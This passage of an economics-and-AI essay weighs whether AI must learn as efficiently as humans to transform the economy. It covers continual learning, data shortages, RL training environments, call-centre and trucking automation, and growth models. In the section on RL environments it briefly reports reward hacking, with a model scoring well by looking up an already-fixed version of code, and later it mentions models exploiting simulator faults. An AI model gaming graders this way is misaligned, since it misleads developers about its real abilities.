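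The right correlation depends on what the copies are trying to learn. Whether a particular email persuades a customer to renew a contract has little to do with what happens at other firms, so the correlation could be close to zero. But whether it was wise to build a factory depends on interest rates, energy prices and demand, which many firms share, so the correlation could easily be 0.3 or more for firms in the same industry.

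The copies can also raise the correlation themselves by making the same choices. If all 1,000 build a factory in the same year, they will mainly learn what happens when everyone builds at once. If none of them tries selling directly to the public, they will learn nothing about it. A developer could make the copies try different strategies, though a firm may object to being assigned an unpromising one.

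Deliberate variation has another benefit that the formula doesn't include. Suppose that 500 copies choose projects by one method and 500 by another during the same months. A recession lowers both groups' results, so much of its effect cancels when the developer compares them. The correlation of 0.1 matters when the copies are estimating how well a method works in general, but it may matter little when they are comparing two methods. It matters again if the better method in a boom is the worse one in a recession. To find that out, the copies need to see several recessions, regardless of the number of firms.

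Patel expects diminishing returns from running more copies of an AI. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. That is plausible for routine consulting, but in work where rare failures matter, such as aircraft maintenance, the millionth copy may be the first to see a particular fault.

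Some lessons also have no value outside the firm, such as which supplier always delivers late or which director has to be consulted before a meeting. This kind of knowledge is a large part of many jobs, and Patel thinks people underrate how much of it most jobs require. A thousand copies of an AI at a thousand firms each have to learn it separately, from one firm's experience.

Forethought suggests getting the data from people instead. If 1,000 workers in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, an AI company would have 300 years of experience within four months. For skills specific to one role, the AI would have to shadow the person doing it, like an apprentice. The 300 years of recordings would teach a model a lot about bookkeeping, but they would not include any consequence that takes longer than four months to appear. Recordings of 1,000 chief executives would therefore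 show a huge number of decisions and hardly any of their results.

Firms may also refuse to share data. According to Forethought, the winning sales pitch to businesses in September 2026 was a promise never to train on their data, because a firm's private knowledge often keeps competitors out. Forethought thinks an AI company could offer a firm more than the knowledge is worth to it, perhaps as shares in the AI company, or train a separate model that only that firm may use. A separate model would protect the firm, but the AI would learn more slowly because it couldn't pool knowledge from different firms.

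Separate models are also expensive to run. A rough calculation in Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) suggests that hardware runs the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 efficiently only when one set of parameters serves more than 2,400 streams of text at once. A large company could use its own version that heavily, but a single user with a personal version might waste more than 99% of the computing power. Patel expects AI companies to subsidise customers who let models learn from their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. He says that merging what many separately updated versions have learned may be harder than updating one of them, but he expects developers to solve this in time.

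### Automating AI research first

The last argument is that even if AI must learn quickly before it can run companies, it need not do so before it transforms AI research. If slow learners can do that research, they might invent the fast learner. The necessity premise would then be true of the systems that run companies, but it wouldn't imply a long wait.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he had reluctantly come to believe AI research would soon be automated from end to end. His position gives him both a close view of the work and a stake in it. Forethought gives the most detailed account of how this automation could lead to data efficiency. Its account starts from what it calls AI-human parity, when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The AIs would still learn more slowly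 than people and cope less well with unfamiliar situations, but they would make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge.

These systems would then look for better ways to learn. They might improve training, make better use of material in a model's input, generate practice data from a small amount of real experience, or find a different kind of method. Forethought suggests that they develop a method on some computer tasks, such as mathematics and programming, and test it on very different ones, such as using accounting software and playing the video game *World of Warcraft*. A method that works across such different tasks would probably also work for ordinary jobs.

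Critics often doubt this last step because trained networks generalise badly. Forethought replies that learning methods generalise much better than the networks they produce. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, worked for both. That example is weaker than it looks, because AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself to learn each one. Forethought's better example is human learning, which evolution shaped for life on the savanna and which people now use to learn string theory, often from a few books and a teacher.

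Patel objected in December 2025 that the plan is circular and called it "super implausible". Researchers have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and the plan relies on systems without "the basic learning capabilities that children have" to find it. He compared the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume.

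But an inefficient search can find an efficient learner, because evolution did. Natural selection produced the human brain even though it involves no reasoning about why an animal died and gets little information from a whole lifetime beyond how many offspring survived. AIs doing research would start with everything people have published, and could work out why an experiment failed before trying the next one. So the plan doesn't assume the efficient learner it has to produce.

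Evolution took an enormous number of generations, a fact that Kokotajlo's premise 4 relies on, so its example doesn't show that the search would be practical. The AI researchers would need to be vastly more efficient than natural selection, though they wouldn't need to be as efficient as a child. Their one large advantage is that this research problem provides plenty of feedback. A researcher can give two learning methods the same small set of examples, see which does better on new tasks, and reuse the same data for the next pair. A process that uses a great deal of data can therefore produce a method for learning from little. But some methods work only in large models, and testing those requires a lot of computing power. Forethought accepts that this could keep AI progress from accelerating.

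Forethought also describes a problem caused by slow learning, which it calls the paradigm tax. Current models understand the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. When AI systems invent its successor, there will be no similar body of material about the new design. A model that needs that many examples could match human researchers on the Transformer but fall behind them on the design it invented. The AIs could write new explanations and practice problems, but that takes time and computing power. Forethought would be surprised if the paradigm tax and the shortage of data better than what human experts can produce together more than doubled the time that the process takes.

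AI might also do most of the research without starting a runaway process. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, which presents Tom Cunningham's argument, points out that AI researchers can work autonomously and still run into diminishing returns. A company would then spend money on AI agents first and on people for whatever the agents couldn't do. Progress would still depend on the people until AI could do every part of the research. If people still had to come up with a new way for AI to learn, automating the rest would give them faster help but wouldn't necessarily produce that breakthrough.

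Patel's other objection is that AI companies don't behave as if they believe the plan. He argues that a company about to automate its best researchers wouldn't need to pay consultants to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. This is weak evidence, because the company may want the revenue from consulting while it works on research, or it may be hedging. By June 2026 Patel was treating the matter as an open question, and he complained that people either dismissed the idea that AI could speed up AI progress or assumed that the process would produce a god.

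If the plan works, the new learner will still need real examples, though far fewer. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries the learner would be able to automate most work within a year, mainly by watching people and using firms' records. That guess depends on the records containing what the learner needs. Even a system that could learn to run a company from ten well-documented mergers couldn't do so if nobody had written down why the executives chose those ten and rejected the others.

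## The case that the needed data does not exist yet

The unrecorded reasons behind those ten mergers are one example of a wider lack of data. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that for most valuable tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, at least in a form that developers could use for training. Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks better data efficiency can't fix this, because even a model that needs a thousandth as much data as today's models can't learn without any.

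Reed's argument and the necessity premise are easy to confuse, but they concern different parts of the earlier formula, *n/r*. Defenders of the necessity premise think AI needs too many examples (*n*). Reed thinks the yearly supply of examples (*r*) is effectively zero until somebody puts AI to work, so the wait is endless however few examples AI needs.

Will DePue also argues, in *A Stargate for Data*, that needed data does not exist yet, because people have never written down the procedures and know-how he calls the dark matter of the internet. He thinks that current methods, with small improvements and more computing power, could automate most knowledge work if developers had data covering it. If he is right, human-like data efficiency is neither necessary nor sufficient for transformative AI.

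### Reading about a task and doing it

Reed starts from the claim that models, like people, get good at what they practise. If training raised a single general ability, models' skills should improve together, but they remain very uneven. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI developers, which describes one engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects one failure in a leading model. Reed doubts this would be necessary if practice on one task reliably improved performance on others, though he says he may be misjudging reinforcement learning.

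The internet has a lot of text about most kinds of work, but nearly all of it is description, commentary or advice. Reed gives the example of Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy. Training on that text teaches a model to write advice that looks good rather than to win. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of on games.

Programming is the exception because the work itself is text. A model that predicts the next line of a program on GitHub is already doing part of a programmer's job, but predicting the next sentence of a book on negotiation isn't negotiating. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, progress in AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other kinds of work are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

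The chess comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because AlphaZero didn't learn from records of human games either. Its developers gave it the rules, and it played against itself. A lab could train an AI to play Dominion the same way. Missing records therefore matter much less when developers can build a realistic practice version of the task, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year trying to build these.

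### How developers manufacture practice

The simplest method is demonstration. An expert does a task and writes down the steps, and the model learns to predict them. Demonstrations also prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which, as Patel points out, only works if the model already has some chance of finding the right answer. Otherwise there are no good attempts to reinforce.

For reinforcement learning, developers build environments, which are practice copies of the software and files a worker would use. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI, describe a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. A copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, such as building a table of revenue by region. Each task has an instruction and a grader. When a verifier can't determine whether the work is correct, the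 grader is often a second model that scores it against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain.

In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody describes a legal example. He heads Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data. Lawyers from large firms write up a scenario from a real project and outline the emails and documents that would have surrounded it. AI helps fill these in, and developers load them into a copy of Google's office software. In one task, the model must work out the maximum liability of one oil company compared with another under a particular law, and an expert writes the rubric. The model may then make a hundred attempts. Foody says a model can't reliably write the rubric for its own mistakes, because it might get half the criteria wrong.

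If the grader is bad, the model learns the wrong behaviour. The people whom Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. In a programming task, for instance, it might look up a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Tasks also need to be neither too hard nor too easy, because if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, training has no better attempt to favour. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time.

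These environments and tasks are expensive, but they cost much less than computing power. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, and usually $200 to $2,000 for a task. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion.

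Nobody has good statistics for the whole industry. *Feeding the machine*, an article from December 2025, gives rough estimates of over $10 billion for that year, most of it from about five companies. DePue puts spending on outside suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year and expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Mercor's annualized revenue had passed $2 billion by June 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Its network has more than 5 million experts, and in July it bought a company that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

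Foody says Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, about as much as 5,000 full-time employees would. At that rate, ten billion hours would take a thousand years. The comparison with Reed's guess is crude, since other companies do this work as well, and an hour spent on a good rubric can guide thousands of attempts by a model. But developers are plainly making collections aimed at particular skills, which are much smaller than an internet's worth of data for every occupation.

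These collections leave out a lot. Foody says that perhaps 1% of AI tests measure how well a model works with others, though most people tell him that 60 or 70% of their tasks involve other people. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, a statement published that November, Foody (2026) distinguished knowledge of how to do a task from knowledge of how a particular company does it. An outside lawyer can supply the first kind, but only the company has the second. Foody had an interest in stressing this distinction because he was selling a service to companies that want to train their own models, but it fits Reed's argument well.

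### Where simulated practice works

A simulator takes a model's action, computes what happens next and eventually returns a score. In chess, the rules determine what happens and who wins, so a model's game against a copy of itself is as informative as any other game. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training. Code is almost as easy to simulate, because a program usually runs in training much as it would for a customer.

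Even in software, a test score can overstate a model's skill. Reed notes that on SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. He expects the problem to be much worse for skills that nobody in the laboratory understands. For example, AI researchers who wanted to make the next model a better politician could score it in a simulated election, but they would have no way to tell whether real voters would respond the same way.

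Self-driving cars fall somewhere between chess and elections. In a case study that *Transformer* cites, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that self-driving cars took decades to develop, while AlphaZero took hours, because real-world testing is limited. Narayanan also discussed these limits with Cotra.

Reed's deeper objection, which he calls Hayekian, concerns markets. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner could gather it. People show what they want by what they buy, and they may not know whether they want a new product until they see it in a shop. Reed suspects that until then the information doesn't exist anywhere, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't reproduce it. He calls this part of his argument speculative.

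It seems right that no simulator could predict a market perfectly, but an imperfect one can still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company compares 1,000 business plans. Their true profits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million. A perfect simulator would find a plan about $3.2 million better than average. If the simulator's errors also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of *s* million dollars, the average real gain from choosing its favourite plan, in millions of dollars, is

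3.2 / √(1 + *s*²)

When *s* is 3, the winning plan looks about $10 million better than average in the simulator but is really about $1 million better. The laboratory would vastly overestimate its progress, as Reed expects, but it would still make some. It could then try the ten most promising plans in the real market, which would be far cheaper than trying all 1,000.

The formula assumes the simulator's errors are unrelated to one another and to the plans' true profits. Reinforcement learning can do much worse than the formula predicts, because it strengthens any behavior that scores well, including exploiting the simulator's faults. For example, if the simulated customers never cancel after a price rise, the model will learn to raise prices.

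### What a laboratory could achieve in secret

Reed named his essay after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He predicts that if a company let its AI researchers spend a year improving their successors inside a data centre, test scores would rise sharply, but in all but a few fields the new systems would disappoint real customers from the start. To improve them further, the company would have to put its models to work and persuade customers to share the results, which other people would notice.

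The necessity premise doesn't rule out a secret breakthrough in the same way, because if the only obstacle is that AI learns slowly, a company could privately develop a better learning method and surprise everyone. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes how progress could accelerate before most of the world knows about it if companies concentrate on automating AI research instead of selling AI widely.

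Forethought expects something in between. It distinguishes a shortage of *coverage*, where data on a skill is missing altogether, from shortages of quantity and quality. A company automating AI research can fix gaps in coverage fairly easily, because the work happens in its own offices and it can study each failure. For most other jobs, Forethought agrees with Reed that the AI would leave the data centre without the data it needs, but expects it to collect that data quickly.

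In his essay, Reed grants for the sake of argument that AI research can be automated, and he accepts that an AI company can learn from its own use of AI in programming and in some legal and marketing work. He was more doubtful when he spoke to *Transformer*. He said that AI research includes many skills that take real experience to learn, and that automated researchers would probably be worst at inventing a new kind of learning method. If he is right, even the first, private stage would be slow.

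Reed concludes that AI policy pays too much attention to what companies do with unreleased models, and that the owners of useful data have more bargaining power than they realise. He may be too confident, since he also mentions that an AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. Such a project would be expensive and hard to hide, but outsiders might not learn how much it had improved the model.

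*Automation's Asymptote*, an essay from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, praised Reed's piece as a counter to "automation doom", the fear that AI will take people's jobs. But his argument is less reassuring for workers than that, because if AI can improve only by doing real jobs, AI companies have a strong reason to use it in as many jobs as possible. Reed suggests that they may take over whole industries one at a time.

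### How much deployment would a fast learner need?

People also start work for which no data exists. The first person to sell a new kind of product has no sales records to study, but may learn a lot from the first fifty customers. An AI that learned as efficiently as that person would need about fifty customers too. The AI would still have to be deployed first, as Reed says, but the delay might be only a few months, and its length would depend largely on data efficiency.

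A reader of DePue's essay proposed roughly this solution, in which models learn on the job from an organisation's private data without passing it back to the AI company. Reed asks how a laboratory could develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought's answer, as described earlier, is to test each learning method on very different digital tasks. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, told *Transformer* that a small number of real tasks might then be enough to confirm that the method works elsewhere.

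Forethought adds that the laboratory's AIs could design practice tasks using what they learn from the internet, paid experts and companies that already use its models. This considerably weakens Reed's argument, which is mostly against the idea of a laboratory that works alone. AI companies already have many customers, although those customers may refuse to share what happens after they take a model's advice.

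Reed also treats the amount of relevant data as fixed, when it depends partly on the learner. Someone who reads a good book about negotiation may negotiate better the next day, because they can turn advice into action. A better learning method might likewise get more out of all the commentary that Reed discounts. But his own hobby suggests a limit to what a learner can get from commentary. He spends weeks preparing for *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, by reading strategy threads and planning each round. By about the fifth minute, he says, his plans have almost nothing to do with the game, because the other players are doing things he couldn't have learned from any thread.

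Reed thinks that collecting the missing data and learning to use it might add several years. He asked *Transformer* to imagine that every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions. Even then, he thinks the AI would need months of recordings to begin with, the first attempt would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. A delay of several years is a serious objection to forecasts of a transformation within months, but it doesn't support the decades in Kokotajlo's fourth premise.

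Skills might also carry over from one field to another, so that AI would not need data on every job. Foody reports that Mercor trained GLM 4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, on 1,800 office tasks from environments like the legal one, using about $500,000 of computing power. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. It also improved on two other tests of professional work, one of which didn't include the collections of files it had practised on. This is evidence of transfer, but it comes from a company that profits from selling such tasks, and all the tests involved professional work at a computer. They don't show that practice with legal documents would help a model run a company.

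Results elsewhere are mixed. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics problems are easy to produce but that skill at them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. A reader who replied to Reed on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that transfer might improve suddenly instead of gradually. Networks sometimes memorise their examples at first and generalise only after long training, an effect called grokking. The reader expected companies to deploy AI in the easiest industries first, perhaps online business software, and use the data from them to make models more general. Reed's argument allows for deployment in the easiest industries. Success in harder ones would depend on how far skills transfer, and nobody knows at what point the sudden improvement would come, if it came at all.

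## Call centres and trucking: would automating data-rich work be transformative?

Kokotajlo's first premise uses call centres and trucking as examples of data-rich work. Call centres record huge numbers of conversations, and a truck's sensors can record every mile, so if plentiful data were enough for automation, it should be well advanced in both by now. The premise also claims that the world wouldn't change very much even if AI took over both jobs completely. So far, this economic claim has held up better than the assumption that plentiful data is enough.

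### Fewer call-centre jobs, but not everywhere

Call-centre employment has started to fall. The workforce-data company Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the worldwide total is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In its data, headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The most recent fall was the steepest.

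The timing suggests that AI is the cause, and a comparison by Revelio Labs somewhat strengthens the case. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work. After ChatGPT was released, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slump in hiring would have affected both. But the comparison can't rule out a cause specific to customer service, such as companies getting customers to solve their own problems in an app.

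The Philippines, which has one of the world's largest call-centre industries, doesn't fit the pattern. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan reports that contact centres and related businesses there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. The industry's association views this positively, according to Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). Punongbayan is more cautious and points out that hiring might have been even faster without AI.

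The two trends are compatible. The global decline began in rich countries, and AI may be helping companies there move work abroad before it eliminates that work. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, according to a study the magazine cites.

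The best-known study of AI in call centres is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. The assistant read the conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. As The Straits Times notes, it raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15%, and less experienced workers gained most. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled agents gained little.

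This is roughly what one would expect from a system that learns slowly but has a lot of data. The model had learned what good agents do from many conversations, so it could help beginners but was of little help to the agents it had learned from.

If every call centre got the same 15% gain and the number of problems stayed constant, companies would need 13% fewer agents. The actual fall is less than half that. So AI assistance alone could account for the whole decline, even if AI has replaced people on few difficult calls.

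### The calls that still reach a person

AI has taken over many routine calls. According to Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*, people in the industry call much of the rest "break/fix", meaning that something is broken, wrong or confusing and the customer expects the person on the phone to put it right.

Call recordings are less useful for automating this work than their number suggests. Suppose a customer has moved house, and the internet company is now charging for both addresses. A transcript of a similar earlier call contains the agent's apology and promise of a refund, but probably not the three billing screens the agent opened or the message to a colleague who had the authority to cancel the old contract. The steps that fixed the problem may have left hardly any record, even though the conversation was recorded in full. This is the gap that DePue and Reed describe,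 and it occurs here in a job generally considered data-rich.

Companies can close some of this gap by recording screens as well as calls, and by letting AI agents use the billing system directly. According to Revelio Labs, the head of the outsourcing company TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%, which would leave at least half the cost in place. Forecasts of job losses range from a few per cent to half of all call-centre jobs over the next decade.

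### Driverless trucks in late 2026

Trucking is much less automated. Aurora Innovation began regular driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said in Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) that it had 25 trucks operating at the end of July 2026. He expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year. By September, the company had ten driverless routes across the southern United States, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026).

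Its competitor Kodiak AI had 35 customer-owned trucks in June (Mogg, 2026, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*). Some of them carry freight with nobody at the wheel in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing area. In September, Kodiak still had a safety observer in the cab on the highway from Dallas to Houston, but the company said the trucks were finishing the run without the observer taking over (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*). On 1 December, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described Kodiak as nearing its driverless highway debut.

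The United States has about 3.5 million truck drivers. Aurora and Kodiak together had about 60 trucks in the middle of the year, or one for every 58,000 drivers. If Aurora reaches 200 trucks, and each does the work of three people because it can run day and night, its fleet will replace fewer than one driver in 5,000.

### What holds the trucks back

People find highway driving easy, and the truck mostly follows a known route in one direction. But Paxton argues that the difficulty of automating it depends on how badly a machine can fail rather than how often it succeeds. A loaded truck at highway speed takes a long way to stop, so the machine has to detect problems early, and a mistake can kill several people.

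A fleet can drive many miles and still record few emergencies. The yearly supply of examples (*r* in the earlier formula) is enormous for ordinary lane-keeping, but it may be close to zero across the whole fleet for a mattress falling off the vehicle ahead in fog. Developers can simulate that event, but they have to think of it first, and the simulation has to accurately reproduce what the sensors would detect.

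Proving that a truck is safe takes even longer than making it safe. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average for all vehicles. If a driverless truck were exactly that safe, its chance of driving *M* million miles without a fatal crash would be

e^(−*M*/100)

This falls below 5% only when *M* reaches about 300. A company therefore needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show from its record alone, with the usual 95% confidence, that its trucks are at least as safe as human drivers. Aurora had driven a little over half a million miles by September. If 200 trucks each drove 150,000 miles a year, they would need ten years to reach 300 million.

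No company intends to wait that long, so developers write a safety case, a structured argument that draws on simulations, test tracks and near misses as well as miles on the road. Kodiak AI (2026) reported that its safety case was 93% ready in September.

An AI driver that learned faster would face much of the same delay. An examiner can pass a new human driver after a short test because millions of people have passed similar tests and then driven tolerably well. A new kind of driver has no such record, however quickly it learned. So the small number of driverless trucks is good evidence that plentiful data doesn't bring automation quickly, but only weak evidence that slow learning is the main obstacle.

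Liability and regulation also slow deployment. A person in the driver's seat of a Tesla can take responsibility for a crash, but it is much less clear who would do so for a truck with nobody in it. The law also requires drivers to put out flares or similar warnings when a truck breaks down, and Paxton notes that this has been a major issue for Aurora because a driverless truck has nobody to do it. Texas began requiring authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

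Driverless trucking also depends on truck manufacturers. Transport Topics reports that Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs a couple of weeks after the first driverless runs. Aurora said in May 2025 that Paccar had asked because of prototype parts in its trucks. In July 2026 Paccar's chief executive said the company still had no plans to take drivers out. Aurora has gone ahead by fitting its system to another manufacturer's trucks. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the new equipment is cheaper and designed to last a million miles. But Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. A better learning algorithm might reduce its research costs, but it wouldn't persuade Paccar to certify a steering system.

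Premises 1 and 2 sort whole jobs into data-rich and data-poor, but trucking, like most jobs, seems to contain some of each.

### What full automation would add to the economy

Suppose AI gets past all of this and takes over both occupations. Economists have a simple way to estimate the gain, called Hulten's theorem after Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. For small changes,

gain in total output ≈ task's share of total costs × proportional fall in its cost

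If a country spends 1% of its output on a task and finds a way to do it for half the price, it can use the savings to make something else, which raises output by about 0.5%.

The United States has 3.5 million truck drivers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put median pay for drivers of heavy trucks at about $57,000 in 2024. Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* counts about 2.6 million frontline call-centre workers in 2025, a figure it credits to CMP Research. Median pay for customer-service representatives was about $43,000. The table adds 40% to wages for benefits and payroll taxes, and assumes American output is $31 trillion a year.

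| | Yearly cost to employers | Share of output | Gain if the cost falls by 80% | Gain if it falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | $280 billion | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Call-centre workers | $156 billion | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Both | $436 billion | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

These figures are probably too high for trucking, because the count of 3.5 million includes people who drive smaller vehicles for less money. The BLS counts only about 2.2 million drivers of heavy trucks.

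The two occupations hold around 3.6% of US jobs, based on the total of about 170 million in 2024 implied by BLS projections in Contact Center Pipeline (2025). Their share of output is smaller because their pay is below average and because a large part of output goes to the owners of capital.

A gain of 1.4% is worth having, but an economy growing 2% a year gains that much in about eight months. To meet Cotra's standard of growing ten times as fast, it would need a gain of this size about every four weeks.

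The obvious complaint is that people would use far more of a service that costs almost nothing. Companies might offer instant help with everything, in any language, at three in the morning. Suppose that demand grows in proportion as the price falls, so that total spending on the service stays the same. The gain is then

*s* × ln(1 / (1 − *x*))

where *s* is the service's share of output and *x* is the proportional fall in its price. With a share of 0.5% and a 99% fall in price, this comes to 2.3%, several times the simple estimate and still only about a year's growth. The effect on the six million people who do these jobs could be severe, but transformative AI is about the size of the change to the world as a whole, and on that point Kokotajlo was right about both of his examples.

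### Hundreds of jobs at once

The strongest objection to premise 1 is that it has to hold for all data-rich work together, and a hundred occupations the size of call-centre work would make up half the economy.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, made the positive case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), replying to people who expect AI to change the world mainly by speeding up research. They cited official American estimates that private research and development has directly added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since the late 1980s. Most growth came from other sources, including heavy investment in equipment and buildings. Wages make up more than half of national income, so an AI that could do ordinary jobs of every kind would have a far larger effect than one that could only do science. They also doubted that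 research would be automated much earlier than other work, because researchers spend a lot of their time on tasks such as handling equipment and coordinating with colleagues, and an AI that could do all of that could do most other jobs too.

The 0.2 figure may be too low, since the benefit of an idea is hard to trace once other companies have copied it. But the argument about ordinary jobs doesn't depend on that figure. If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI that needs more data than humans do could still transform the economy by automating ordinary, data-rich occupations one after another.

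Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the contrary view, that the remaining human tasks would become bottlenecks, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When machines make some tasks very cheap, those tasks shrink as a share of the economy, and growth increasingly depends on the tasks machines still can't do. If software could draw up the plans for a house in a minute, bricklayers would still need just as long to build it. Cunningham's model of AI research has the same structure.

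### If machines did half of all tasks

The disagreement is mostly about the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When *σ* is zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, just as each car needs four wheels and one engine. The higher *σ* is, the more easily people can replace expensive tasks with cheap ones.

Imagine an economy in which every task matters equally and workers divide their time evenly among them. AI then takes over half the tasks and does 100 times as much of each as people used to. The displaced workers move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much labour as before. Compared with its old level, output is

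[½ × 100^*ρ* + ½ × 2^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

(The formula is undefined at *σ* = 0 and *σ* = 1, so the table uses its limits at those points.) In the last column, the displaced workers find nothing useful to do, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 1.

| Elasticity *σ* | Output if displaced workers move to the other tasks | Output if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | unchanged |
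| 0.5 | 3.9 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 14 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 33 times | 30 times |

Hulten's theorem would have predicted a gain of only about 50%, because it applies to changes too small to alter how workers spend their time. So adding up the modest gains from a hundred occupations understates the total when displaced workers can move to other jobs, even if bottlenecks are severe.

With an elasticity of 1 or more, broad automation is plainly transformative. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would level off at about 4 times its old level, even with unlimited amounts of the automated tasks. Reaching ten times would require AI to do 68% of tasks, or 90% if the elasticity were zero. In 2020, Cotra guessed that methods like those of the time could automate over 5% of economically valuable work. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating exactly 5% would raise output by about 11% if displaced workers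 moved to the remaining tasks.

The history of farming suggests that the elasticity of substitution between broad kinds of work is below 1. Machines made food much cheaper to produce, and rich countries ended up spending a smaller share of their income on it. The elasticity may rise with time, because people find more ways around a bottleneck, as when cheap video calls replace some business trips. About 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for the first decade or two, though nobody has measured it for automation on this scale.

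Whether a fourfold increase counts as transformative then depends on how fast it comes. Over ten years it would mean growth of nearly 15% a year, far more than any rich country has experienced but still short of Cotra's standard. Over forty years it would mean 3.5% a year, which several countries have managed without AI. By most estimates, Britain's income per person about doubled in the century after 1760, so a fourfold rise within a decade or two would be larger and faster than the rise during the industrial revolution.

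Trucking's record suggests that automating data-rich work could be slow. Companies have worked on driverless trucks for more than ten years, and Paxton lists several that gave up or collapsed. If each data-rich occupation needed its own company like Aurora, the gains would arrive slowly enough to look like ordinary growth. The hope for faster gains rests on general models, which can take on a new kind of office work without a new company or new hardware.

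There is already some evidence about the last column of the table. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success or software and data, where pay was better. Half moved to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money, and AI may well automate those next. If the tasks left to people are mainly the ones in premise 2, such as managing companies and designing chips, few former call-centre agents or truck drivers will be able to help with them. Those tasks employ a small part of the workforce, but a shortage of people who can do them would limit the gain from automating everything else.

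## Chip design and AI research

Kokotajlo lists designing chips and writing papers on AI theory among the kinds of transformative work that offer too few examples for a slow learner. These are the only two on his list where a computer can check much of the result. By December 2026, AI agents had designed complete processors, and AI systems had settled several famous open problems in theoretical computer science. AI systems did much worse at research on AI itself, especially when no program could score the answer.

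### From specification to silicon

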